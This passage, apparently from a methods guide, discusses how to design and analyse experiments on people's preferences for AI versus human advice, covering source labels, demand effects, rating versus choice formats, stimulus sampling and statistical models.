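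In 2022, Markus Langer and colleagues found that calling the same kind of system an algorithm, artificial intelligence or a computer program changed how complex people thought it was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. The label "AI-generated" is also ambiguous. Altay and Gilardi found that readers distrusted headlines with this label because they assumed AI had produced them without any human involvement. A researcher who means "drafted by AI and checked by an editor" should therefore say so. This may not raise ratings, since the joint label in the medical study did no better than the AI-only label, but readers would be judging the arrangement the researcher had in mind.

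Different descriptions of an AI can also appeal to different people. In the US nurse experiment, participants who were more sceptical of doctors and medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but their scepticism was almost unrelated to how they rated ChatGPT (−0.04). Landrum and colleagues suggest that the AI nurse appealed to sceptics because it sounded medically trained without belonging to the medical establishment. The analysis was exploratory and the correlation weak, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

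Meta-analyses confirm that people's preference between AI and human advice depends heavily on which human the AI is compared with. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a small average preference against AI (−0.21 in standardised terms). They argue that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it. The average was −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01 when the human was a non-expert. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a strong preference against AI (−1.20) to a strong preference for it (0.78).

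They also compared study designs and found an average of −0.38 when each participant judged both the AI and the human, against −0.19 when different groups judged them. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, also found that AI does better when different groups do the judging. This may be because seeing the two side by side reminds people of what a machine lacks. But the studies also differed in subject and in many other ways, so the design may not be the cause.

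According to *AI aversion or appreciation?*, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. The effect size was 0.27 in favor of AI in those cases and 0.50 in favor of humans in all others. People would prefer a human for most personal advice, at least if they want an adviser to understand their circumstances.

Another meta-analysis, which the American Marketing Association summarises in *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, distinguishes bystanders, who evaluate what an adviser produced, from people deciding whether to accept a recommendation. It found a preference for humans only among the people deciding. Readers of a transcript are usually bystanders, so a transcript study could understate users' reluctance to take an AI's advice. In the medical label experiments, however, the readers were bystanders and still preferred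 the human.

Zehnle and colleagues report that aversion has weakened over two decades and is now close to zero, especially in judgments of competence. The newest meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026), still finds that customers respond less favourably to AI on average, across 468 effects. In the July 2025 US nurse experiment, participants rated the human nurse 0.58 higher on competence than the AI nurse. Aversion has evidently not declined in every comparison, and AI probably fares worst when compared with a licensed professional.

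Describing each source in several ways is a sensible precaution, for the same reason that a study needs several transcripts. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory debated it with a chatbot. Some thought they were talking to a person, whom the researchers described as a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. The results were similar for all three descriptions, so no single occupation was responsible for them.

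### Demand effects

Participants may guess what a study is about and answer accordingly, which researchers call a demand effect. A "written by AI" label is a fairly strong hint. Someone who sees it may conclude that the researchers expect people to distrust AI, and may give a lower rating to oblige them.

Demand effects are often small in ordinary survey experiments. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them, chosen at random, what the researchers expected to find. This information didn't change the results, and even paying people to give the expected answers didn't consistently change them. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth hinted at the answer they wanted in 11 standard tasks and estimated that demand shifted answers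 by about 0.13 standard deviations on average.

Neither project tested AI labels, so their results may not apply to studies that do. An effect of 0.13 is modest, but it is about half the size of the label effect on medical advice. People also hear a great deal about distrust of AI, so they may find the expected answer easier to guess than in a study of foreign policy. Finally, both projects studied written surveys, and the effect can be very large face to face, as the experiment with two identical phones in Bangalore showed.

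Some results are hard to explain as demand effects. Readers of the AI-labelled medical advice rated it as less reliable and less empathetic, but just as easy to understand. People who only wanted to please the researchers would probably have marked it down on everything. Ballot and colleagues had predicted that their chatbot would persuade more people when it was labelled as an AI. But compared with a control group, participants' confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 13.8 percentage points when they thought they were debating a person and by 7.9 when they knew it was an AI. Participants trying to confirm the prediction would have shown a larger drop with the AI label, though they could have guessed the prediction wrongly. An earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues, on conspiracy theories of all kinds, found no meaningful difference between the labels.

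Researchers can test directly for demand effects, in which participants give the ratings they think the researchers want. They tell one random group that they expect AI advice to get lower ratings, tell another that they expect higher ratings, and tell a third nothing. If the AI label lowers ratings by 0.4 points in the first group and 0.3 in the second, participants' guesses about the study's aim can't explain much of the effect. Showing each participant only one label also helps, because it makes the comparison less obvious, and so does asking about the source only after the ratings.

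### Deception and its alternatives

The crossed design requires false labels, and making people believe them can take a lot of work. Ballot and colleagues invented reasons for the conversation, delayed the replies, added spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. They recruited people who had already agreed to take part in deceptive studies and instructed the chatbot to admit to being an AI if anyone asked. Afterwards, they explained the deception and let participants withdraw their data. They also removed 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, which may have left a more credulous group in that condition.

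Deceiving participants about who wrote a text is easier to justify when they have little at stake. A participant loses almost nothing by believing for two minutes that a physician wrote a paragraph about acid reflux when an AI drafted it. But a participant who described a painful experience and felt comforted by a stranger's reply may feel humiliated to learn that the reply came from an AI. False labels can also make members of a survey panel suspicious of true ones in other researchers' later studies.

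A vignette often makes deception unnecessary. Participants who read about an invented patient and nurse, Nurse Dobson, know or can easily be told that the situation is made up, so the label is part of the story. Telling participants that a situation was invented did no noticeable harm in the political experiments, although they didn't test AI labels.

When the advice is real, researchers can compare honest labels with no labels, as Meincke and colleagues did. Nobody reads a false label, and the difference between the groups is the effect of telling people the source. A company deciding whether to disclose that its adviser is an AI needs to know this effect. The comparison can't show how people would react to the AI's advice under a human name, which few honest organisations need to know.

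Meincke and colleagues also had a third group, who chose an adviser before seeing any advice and picked the AI only 27.4% of the time, compared with 46.8% in the honestly labelled group. The third group was asked whether they would prefer to receive advice from a human expert or an AI, while the honestly labelled group was asked which of two pieces of advice was more useful. In the abstract, Meincke and colleagues attribute the higher figure to people seeing how good the AI's advice was, but they acknowledge that the different wording may explain part of the increase.

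## What participants are asked to judge

Suppose a researcher has two chatbots' replies to Dana's question about resigning and wants to know which one people prefer. Participants could score each reply, choose between them, say which chatbot they would ask again, or say which one they would let write to Dana's boss. An abstract could describe any of these answers as a preference, but the same person may give one chatbot's reply a higher score and choose the other chatbot to write to Dana's boss.

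### Ratings, rankings and choices

A rating measures how good people think each reply is, so it can show that they liked both or disliked both. But people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, the harshest rater's average was 2.30 out of 5 and the most generous rater's was 3.65. The share of scores at the very ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. A rater's generosity raises both scores and cancels out if the same person rates both replies to Dana, but it adds noise if different people rate them.

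Ranking avoids this problem but doesn't show how much better a participant thinks one reply is than another. Someone who ranks four replies may think the first is excellent and the rest useless, or may barely be able to tell them apart.

In a forced choice, participants rank two options. People seem to agree somewhat more on choices than on ratings. In the same aesthetic study, the correlation between each expert's ordering and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for choices and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. Statistical models can also use many such choices to place the options on a scale.

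A forced choice makes a weak preference look the same as a strong one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants which of two chatbot answers they would prefer to receive, and whether it was much better or only slightly better. When participants repeated 75 of these comparisons in another session, they favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% for answers they had first called much better and 58.6% for those they had called slightly better, which is not far above the 50% expected from random choice. With so few comparisons, the gap between the two figures could be due to chance. Still, asking about strength takes participants one extra click, and it lets the researcher check whether a narrow win consists mostly of weak preferences.

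Some researchers add an "about the same" option, but how often people use it depends partly on the instructions. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), participants comparing two dialogues used it in 22% of their judgments. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) told participants to call two tutoring dialogues equal only when absolutely necessary. Some participants used it at most twice in 30 pairs on any of the four qualities they judged.

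"Neither" differs from "about the same", which can mean that two replies are equally good or equally useless. Without a "neither" option, a bad reply can win because the other is worse. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of chatbot answers in several languages, people picked a winner in 53% of the comparisons where both answers contained made-up information. A "neither" option would have let them reject both. But the option doesn't show why participants reject both replies, and some may choose it just to finish a tiring comparison quickly.

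In best-worst scaling, participants see a short list and mark the best and worst items. With four items, these two marks settle five of the six pairwise comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. The format suits long lists of features that people would otherwise all rate as important. In *Patient-Centered Communication Preferences in AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots*, Angermayr, Neuendorf and Scherr (2026) used it with 414 US adults to find the six ways of communicating that people most wanted from healthcare providers. Another 268 people then chose between chatbots with different combinations of these features. This second group most valued reflective listening, in which the chatbot shows that it has understood what the user said, and an assessment that covers several symptoms.

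Best-worst scaling can't show whether people want even the top item very much. Angermayr and colleagues' list also came from a question about healthcare providers, so a feature that matters only with a machine, such as being able to delete the conversation, had little chance of reaching the second study. People may also like the idea of reflective listening but find it irritating when a chatbot repeats their problem back to them.

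### Judging one reply or two

Participants can also judge an option differently when they see it alone (separate evaluation) than when they see it beside others (joint evaluation). Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 69 students to imagine buying ice cream on a beach. One vendor served 8 ounces in an underfilled 10-ounce cup, and the other served 7 ounces in an overfilled 5-ounce cup. Students who saw only one serving would pay an average of $1.66 for the larger amount and $2.26 for the smaller. Students who saw both would pay $1.85 for the larger and $1.56 for the smaller.

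Hsee had already proposed an explanation in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996). Most people don't know whether 8 ounces is a generous serving, but anyone can see that a cup is overflowing. When people judge one option alone, they rely on features that are easy to evaluate, even if others matter more. A second option lets them compare the harder features, so they give those features more weight.

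The effect has replicated, although it may be smaller than Hsee found. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at a conference on psychological methods, describes a replication with 403 participants. People who saw only one serving again valued the smaller one more, but the standardised difference was 0.32, compared with 0.74 in the original. Support for the reverse preference in joint evaluation was weaker, which is surprising because that preference seems the more obvious of the two.

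This applies to chatbots too. Suppose one reply to Dana is warm and well organised, while another is plainer but warns her that she will lose her annual bonus if she leaves before March. A reader who sees both notices that the first reply left out the bonus. Dana, who sees only the first, has no reason to notice the omission and may be delighted with the advice. Warmth is easy to judge from a single reply but completeness is hard, so readers comparing the two could prefer the plainer reply while users gave it lower ratings.

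Comparing two options can also make the difference between them seem more important than it would feel to someone with only one, an effect Hsee and Zhang (2004) called distinction bias. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari and colleagues (2021) repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments. People who compared imaginary outcomes, such as selling 80 books or 160, predicted a larger difference in happiness than was found between people who each considered only one outcome. They did not overpredict the difference when the outcomes differed in kind. *Distinction Bias*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists the overall result as mixed. If the pattern extends to advice, readers will overestimate how much happier Dana would be with ten tips than with five, but not how differently she would feel about being told to stay or to go.

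Sunstein (2018) argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that the experiments don't settle which kind of evaluation is more reliable. For a study of chatbots, the better kind depends on what the study claims. Most users get one reply, so separate evaluation is the better guide to how satisfied they will be. A hospital choosing between two chatbots will and should compare them, because it wants to know if one leaves out a warning. Joint evaluation can also predict behavior well: in one comparison of survey formats with real votes, paired profiles came closest to the votes.

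Few studies use purely joint or purely separate evaluation. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) point out in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* that someone who judges options one at a time may remember the earlier ones and compare. If each participant rates four replies in turn, only the first rating is fully separate. Researchers who randomise the order can analyse only the first ratings and see whether the result changes.

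### When ratings and choices disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, measured how often ratings and pairwise comparisons of a language model's answers disagree. People rated single answers from 1 to 7, and people also compared the same answers in pairs, choosing the better one or calling them equal. The ratings and comparisons disagreed for about 59% of 500 pairs. In 27.5% of the pairs, the ratings were tied but the comparison had a winner, and in 17.5% it was the other way round. In 14.2%, the ratings and the comparison had opposite winners.

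People who used the same format also disagreed about this much, so these rates don't show that the format changed anyone's mind. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the verdict of three others, counting half a point when one side said "equal" and the other picked a winner. Agreement was 62.7%. Scored the same way, agreement between the ratings and the comparisons is 63.1%. The two checks combined people's answers differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but most of the 59% could come from close pairs and differences between people.

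The performance of the model's improved versions gives better evidence that format affects judgments. Bansal and colleagues built one version using pairwise feedback and another using ratings, and measured how much each improved on the original model's win rate against a reference model. When people compared answers in pairs, the pairwise version gained 11.2 percentage points and the ratings version gained 5.3. When people rated answers, the gains were about 4 and 5 points, respectively. Whether a developer saw a clear winner or almost no difference would therefore have depended on which format they used to evaluate the versions.

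Experiments with language models as judges suggest that comparisons magnify small differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) made the losing answer in each pair more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed the judges' preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but only 9% of the time when the judges scored each answer alone. In another test, where the answers were equally good by design, the judges gave identical scores at least 84% of the time but called a tie in at most 7.3% of comparisons. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two other models scored competing answers only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale, yet still picked winners and often changed their pick when asked again.

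Ratings can hide strong preferences, so they are not always safer than comparisons. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested models that judge recorded speech. For about 85% of recordings, one model gave the same whole-number score with and without added silence, but when it compared the two versions directly, it chose the one with silence only 7% of the time. Comparisons detect small differences of every kind, so the researcher has to decide whether a detected difference matters.

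People may not behave like these judges, most of which are old models. A researcher can find out by randomly assigning participants either to rate one reply or to compare two. These groups differ in both the scale they use and the number of replies they see, so separating the two effects requires a third group that sees both replies and rates each. Hsee's ice cream experiment avoided the problem by asking everyone how much they would pay.

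### Position on the screen

Some people favour whatever they see first. Suppose 66% of readers choose the cautious reply to Dana when it is on the left, and 54% when it is on the right. A researcher who always puts it on the left will report 66%. Researchers can correct for this by counterbalancing, which means showing each order equally often. The average is then 60%, and the effect of position is six points, half the difference between the two figures.

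Counterbalancing stops position from favouring one reply, but inattentive participants still make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. For example, if a fifth of participants always click on the left and 70% of the others prefer the cautious reply, the researcher will find that 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66% chose the cautious reply.

To measure how much the order of the answers affected people's verdicts, *PARIKSHA* repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the answers swapped. People gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average, so order can't have mattered much there. A lower figure would have been harder to interpret, because people also change their minds when the order stays the same. Repeating some pairs in the original order as well would separate the effect of order from this inconsistency.

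### What the question asks, and on whose behalf

Participants who are asked "Which reply is better?" are judging a text. If the question is "Which would you accept?", they are making a decision, and someone may admire a well-argued case for resigning without intending to resign. "Which would you ask again?" concerns replies that participants haven't seen, so their answer also depends on what they think of the adviser. "Which would you let act for you?" adds the risk of a mistake that they may have no chance to correct.

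Participants' ratings and choices can conflict. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, 195 participants each chose 16 times between an empathetic reply from a person and one from an AI. They chose the person 62.1% of the time, and 72% of them chose the person more than half the time, even though they rated the AI's replies higher. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, reports that people still prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it. A developer who had only the ratings might expect people to switch to the AI.

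Participants can also answer from different viewpoints. They can answer for themselves, for the user in the story, or as outside judges. A participant with a rich spouse might take the advice to resign if they were in Dana's place, but expect it to alarm Dana and think it bad advice for someone with four months of savings. The question "Which reply do you prefer?" doesn't specify a viewpoint, so participants will probably answer from different ones.

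Outside judges can rate AI more favorably than people choosing for themselves. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, 556 people read about other people's experiences and compared replies from humans and an AI. They preferred the AI's replies even when they knew who had written them. Viewpoint may not fully explain the contrast with the 62.1% who chose a person's empathy, because the outside judges had read the replies.

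Readers who answer on behalf of the user have to predict the user's reaction, and they may not be very good at it. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* asked readers which of two systems the user would find more satisfying. Two readers of the same pair of dialogues chose the same one of three possible answers 47.4% of the time, which is 0.19 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The dialogues may have been hard to tell apart, and nobody could check the predictions by asking the users, because they were language models.

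### Three advisors built from each person's values

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked the same people several of these questions about the same chatbots. The 121 participants, all adults in the United States or Britain, first read 21 short descriptions of people and rated how much they resembled each person. The ratings showed, for instance, whether a participant put caring for friends above personal success.

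Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas that each set two values against each other. In one, a best friend's thirtieth birthday party clashes with preparing for an important presentation at work. Three chatbots replied to each dilemma, and the participant's own scores determined what each chatbot said. The table below shows the replies to the birthday dilemma for someone who put friends first. The last column gives each chatbot's share of choices across all participants and dilemmas.

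| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows your friend that you care | 31% |
| Shares decision only | Go to the party | Keeping commitments under pressure builds your reputation | 29% |
| Shares reasons only | Stay home and prepare | You can't be a warm friend when you are exhausted | 40% |

Before the study, 42 other readers checked the replies without knowing what the researchers intended. A reply qualified only if these readers identified both the intended decision and value in at least 85% of cases. They identified the decision 98% of the time and the value 94%. They had more trouble distinguishing the reasons in two replies that made the same recommendation, rating the difference at only 3.02 out of 5. Participants may also have noticed little difference between the first two advisors,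 which could explain why those advisors' shares were so close.

For each dilemma, participants chose which advisor they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision. They chose the advisor that agreed only with their reasons more often than the others, by 8.3 and 10.1 percentage points, and both differences were statistically significant. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative to their own view when it appeals to things they care about.

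That may be right, but two of the three advisors always made the same recommendation, so they split the votes of anyone who agreed with it. Together they won 60% of choices. If participants had been evenly divided over what to do and had cared about nothing else, the third advisor would have won 50% and the others 25% each. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) also found that adding a third option can change which of the others people favour. Park and colleagues had already written the fourth reply for each dilemma, with the opposite decision and the opposite reason. If they had included it, two advisors would have recommended each decision and two would have given each kind of reason.

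The participant's "own" decision was also inferred from the questionnaire, since nobody asked participants what they would do. Of the 121 participants, 107 put the welfare of others above success and power. The third advisor therefore gave most people considerate reasons for looking after their career, for example by taking the better-paid job or charging a friend for a piano performance. Many may have wanted to do that anyway. When participants explained their overall favourite, 31 said it matched their own thinking, values or choices, and 10 of those had picked the advisor that supposedly disagreed with their decision.

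Participants next considered new tasks without seeing what any advisor would say. For six situations, including an apology to a friend, a $1,000 charity donation and a choice between job applicants, they said which advisor, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would let act on their behalf. They also read five messages from friends who wanted advice, and chose between writing back themselves and having an advisor draft a reply they could edit.

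Among people who chose an advisor at least once, preferences shifted by 12.9 points from the earlier favourite, which shared only their reasons, towards the advisor that shared both their reasons and their decision. No advisor was significantly ahead on the new tasks. People may want a challenge when they are thinking and agreement when they delegate, but the shift could also have occurred because the situations were different or because participants now had to rely on a short recap and their memory of the advisors.

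Refusals changed more, with participants turning down all three advisors in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% about drafting and 38% about acting. The consulting and acting figures are the easiest to compare because they come from the same six situations. However, the two questions appeared together on one screen, which may have encouraged participants to treat them differently. Asking separate groups would show whether the gap is as wide when people consider only one role. The drafting figure came from different situations, where the alternative was to write the message oneself, which many people may enjoy doing for a friend.

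These percentages would not have shown up in the first part of the study, where participants had to pick somebody. But the new tasks were hypothetical, like the dilemmas, so no advisor actually sent an apology or gave away money. People might refuse more often if a real friend were waiting for the message, or less often after seeing an advisor write a few good ones.

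## Counting choices and estimating uncertainty

Suppose 100 people compare two replies to Dana, and 60 prefer the one that tells her to stay in her job until she has another offer. A different 100 people would probably have given a slightly different count. The usual 95% interval for a share *p* among *n* people is

*p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which here runs from 50.4% to 69.6%. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

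Researchers can also test the count against an even split with an exact test, which gives the probability that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly. The chance of exactly *k* heads in 100 tosses is C(100, *k*)/2¹⁰⁰, where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tosses out of 100. Adding up the chances of 60 or more heads and of 40 or fewer gives *P* = .057, just above the conventional cutoff of .05. The interval excluded 50% only because its formula is an approximation. An exact interval runs from 49.7% to 69.7%. Which side of the cutoff the result falls on hardly matters, because either way the data fit anything from an even split to a majority of more than two thirds.

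### Several choices from one person

Participants usually make more than one choice, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Someone who dislikes risk will prefer cautious advice about jobs, loans and rashes, so the researcher learns less from that person's second and third answers than from the answers of new people. The 968 choices among the three advisors in Park and colleagues' study came from only 121 participants.

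If each person makes *m* choices and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the overall share is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be if all the choices were independent. Suppose 100 people make eight choices each, and 54% of the 800 choices go to the cautious reply. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 3.1 times as large and the margin of error is 6.1 points, so the true share could be below half. Treating the choices as independent would give a margin of only 3.5 points and make a majority seem established. In the first phase in Bangalore, the recomputed counts imply a correlation of only about 0.1, but it won't be that low everywhere.

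The simplest remedy is to calculate one score per person, such as the share of the eight choices that went to the cautious reply, and analyse the 100 scores. This accounts for the correlation without estimating it.

### Situations are a sample too

Averaging by person still ignores the uncertainty that comes from testing only some of the possible situations. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, Wells and Windschitl (1999) use studies of whether jurors believe child witnesses to explain why this is a mistake. Some studies found that jurors believed children less than adults, some found no difference, and some found that they believed children more. Most had filmed one child and one adult reading the same script, so they showed only whether that child was more convincing than that adult. When Wells and two colleagues instead filmed 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds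 and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between the groups.

Wells and Windschitl therefore treat a study with one example per category as having a sample size of one, however many people take part. Adding participants can even make the results more misleading. If the researcher picks an unusually convincing child and an unconvincing adult, a large study will produce a significant difference in the wrong direction, which they call a diametrical error. Using two examples of each helps only a little. If children and adults are equally credible on average, there is still a one in three chance that both children will be rated above both adults or the reverse.

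Psychologists know in principle that a study needs several examples of each category it compares, but they often overlook this. Wells and Windschitl emailed academics a description of a study in which one man and one woman asked strangers for directions. Fewer than 15% of the psychology faculty pointed out that the study needed more men and women. When the description named the two as Frank and Judy, 63% did. Similarly, restating "people prefer cautious chatbots" as "people preferred transcript 4 to transcript 7" makes it obvious that the study compared only two transcripts.

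Let *n* people each judge the same *m* situations. The variance of the average effect is

*σ*ₚ²/*n* + *σ*ₛ²/*m* + *σ*ₑ²/(*nm*),

where *σ*ₚ is the standard deviation of the effect between people, *σ*ₛ is its standard deviation between situations, and *σ*ₑ covers everything else, including one person's reaction to one particular situation. As with the variation between transcripts, recruiting more people does nothing to shrink the middle term. Each situation usually has its own transcript, so *σ*ₛ also includes any oddities in the writing.

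Suppose the effect is the share of people who choose the cautious reply, and it varies between situations with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The middle term alone then gives a margin of 1.96 × 15/√3, or about 17 points, with three situations, and about 5 points with thirty. The table adds a standard deviation of 20 points between people and 43 points for the remainder, which are reasonable for a choice between two options when opinion is fairly evenly split.

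| People | Everyone judges the same 3 situations | Everyone judges the same 30 | Each person judges 3 drawn from 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±18.1 points | ±6.8 points | ±8.3 points |
| 1,000 | ±17.1 points | ±5.5 points | ±5.7 points |
| Unlimited | ±17.0 points | ±5.4 points | ±5.4 points |

The margins in the first column are too narrow because they assume that the researcher knows the standard deviation between situations. A researcher who estimates it from three situations should replace 1.96 with 4.30, the value from the *t* distribution. If the estimate were 15 points, the margin would be 37 points. With thirty situations, the correction makes little difference.

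The last column offers the best trade-off. No participant answers more questions than in the first column, but with 1,000 people the margin is two thirds smaller. *Discrete choice experiments*, a guide for communication researchers, recommends random subsets as a simple way to handle a large set of materials. However, a participant may never see some kinds of situation, so the researcher learns less about individuals. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give variance formulas for many such designs. They show that, for a given number of answers per person, giving every participant different materials always provides more statistical power than giving everyone the same ones, if the researcher can produce enough materials.

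Not every study needs the middle term. A clinic that will use a chatbot for exactly three illnesses can treat them as fixed, and with 1,000 people its margin would be about 2 points. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) makes the same distinction between fixed factors and random factors, which the researcher wants to generalise over. Researchers who write "people prefer" without naming the illnesses are generalising, so they need the wider margin. Judd, Westfall and Kenny complained in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that psychologists seldom accounted for this, despite many warnings.

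One objection to treating situations as a random sample is that researchers rarely draw them at random. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) replies that the calculation only requires that the researcher could have chosen other situations, and that we already treat volunteers as a sample of people on the same grounds. This is fair, but the formula can't correct for an unrepresentative selection. If all thirty situations involve patients who expect antibiotics, the margin of error will be narrow, but the average will be wrong for patients in general.

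### Looking at each situation separately

Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, thinks researchers have worried about the wrong problem when choosing study materials. In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), he, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis propose choosing them mainly for internal validity, so that any effect arises for the reason the researcher has in mind. Their Mix-and-Match procedure divides the possible materials into types and samples from each in a documented, repeatable way. In *Stimulus Plots* (2025), Simonsohn argues that five to ten well-chosen examples are often more than enough, and that consistency across them matters more than their average.

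A stimulus plot shows the result for every situation, sorted by size, alongside the spread that chance alone would produce if the true effect were the same everywhere. This comparison is important because results vary even when the true effect doesn't. Suppose 60% of people would choose the cautious reply in each of 20 situations, and a separate group of 50 people judges each one. The highest share will typically be around 73% and the lowest around 47%. A researcher who saw only the 47% might try to explain why the preference reversed in that situation, when the difference was due to chance.

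Simonsohn applied the method to a published experiment with 20 pairs of vignettes about revealing someone's secret misdeed. Participants found it more acceptable to reveal an intentional misdeed than an unintentional one, with averages of 3.20 and 2.55. Only 11 of the 20 pairs showed a significant difference on their own. The largest difference was for a man who had cut himself, either deliberately because of emotional pain or accidentally while chopping vegetables. Participants may have wanted to reveal the deliberate injury to get him help rather than to punish a misdeed. The overall averages don't show this problem. The other nine pairs may still have an effect, since each pair had far fewer responses than the whole study.

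The same plot can show that the situations are too alike. In *LinkedOut*, Simonsohn (2025) examined an experiment that sent connection requests from invented LinkedIn profiles, using 197 pairs of AI-generated photographs of young Black and white men. The white profiles' acceptance rate was about 3 points higher on average. Individual pairs ranged from 25 points in favour of the white photo to 17 points in favour of the Black one, but chance alone would have produced nearly that much variation. Simonsohn looked at the photos and found that many could have shown the same two men, so the 197 pairs may have included only a few meaningfully different pairs of faces.

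In *Reply to Data Colada*, Evsyukova, Mill and Rusche (2025) largely accept the criticism of their photographs but do not accept that it affects their results. The image collection they worked from contained only about 40 suitable Black men, so they had to create variations. They had also kept the photos similar on purpose. With eight profiles per US state, more varied photos might have given some states more attractive faces by chance and spoiled the comparison between states. Adding enough profiles to prevent this would have required tens of thousands of fake accounts.

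Researchers who study AI advice could easily repeat the problem by asking a language model for 200 versions of Dana's dilemma. If Dana is a sensible office worker with a few months of savings in every version, the estimated variation between situations will be very small and the margin of error will be misleadingly narrow.

The number of situations a study needs depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Simonsohn's five to ten situations are a sensible number for checking whether explanations make advice more acceptable for the expected reason, but too few for estimating the average effect if it varies much between situations. With eight situations and a standard deviation of 15 points between their effects, the margin of error is at least 10 points. The plots are worth making in either case, and they require no extra data.

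### Models for choices and ratings

Averages become awkward when people judge different numbers of situations or when the researcher varies several things at once. A mixed logistic model handles both. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the probability that person *i* chooses the guideline advice in situation *j*, and let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the advice came with an explanation and 0 if it didn't. Then

log(*p*ᵢⱼ/(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*ᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + *w*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ.

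The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The term *u*ᵢ is the person's general leaning, *v*ⱼ is the effect of the situation, and *w*ⱼ is how far the explanation's effect in that situation departs from the average. The model treats *u*, *v* and *w* as draws from normal distributions and estimates their spread. Leaving out *w* brings back the original mistake of treating the explanation as equally effective in every situation. If each person sees some advice with an explanation and some without, the model should also include a term for how the explanation's effect varies between people.

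Suppose *β*₀ is 0 and *β*₁ is 1.1. In an average situation, someone with no leaning chooses the guideline advice 50% of the time without an explanation and 75% with one. Someone who favours it (*u* = 1) goes from 73% to 89%, and someone who leans the other way (*u* = −1) goes from 27% to 52%. If these three kinds of people were equally common, the overall share would rise by 22 points, compared with 25 for someone with no leaning. Researchers should report the change in the overall share along with *β*₁, because few readers can picture a change of 1.1 in log odds.

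Three situations are too few to give a reliable estimate of how much situations vary, although the software will still print one. It is better to treat the three as fixed, report the results for each, and limit the conclusion to them.

Ratings need a different model because their steps may be unequal. The move from 1 to 2 on a trust scale may mean more to people than the move from 5 to 6. A cumulative link model uses only the order of the answers. For a rating *Y*ᵢⱼ and each cut-point *k* on the scale,

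log(P(*Y*ᵢⱼ ≤ *k*)/P(*Y*ᵢⱼ > *k*)) = *θ*ₖ − (*βx*ᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ).

The thresholds *θ*ₖ separate each answer from the next, and the researcher estimates their spacing from the data. As with choices, the researcher can let *β* vary between situations. Suppose people answer "no", "perhaps" or "yes" when asked if they would follow some advice, and the thresholds are −1 and 1. Without an explanation, an average person has a 27% chance of answering "no", 46% "perhaps" and 27% "yes". With an explanation that has *β* = 1, the chances become 12%, 38% and 50%.

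This model assumes that the explanation shifts people's answers by the same amount at every threshold. If it persuades some people and annoys others, answers will move from the middle to both ends, and *β* may be close to zero even though the explanation had a large effect. A chart of the answers in each condition will show this.

### Ranking several chatbots

When participants compare more than two chatbots in pairs, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model to put them in order. It gives each chatbot a strength *π* and assumes that

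P(*a* beats *b*) = *π*ₐ/(*π*ₐ + *π*ᵦ).

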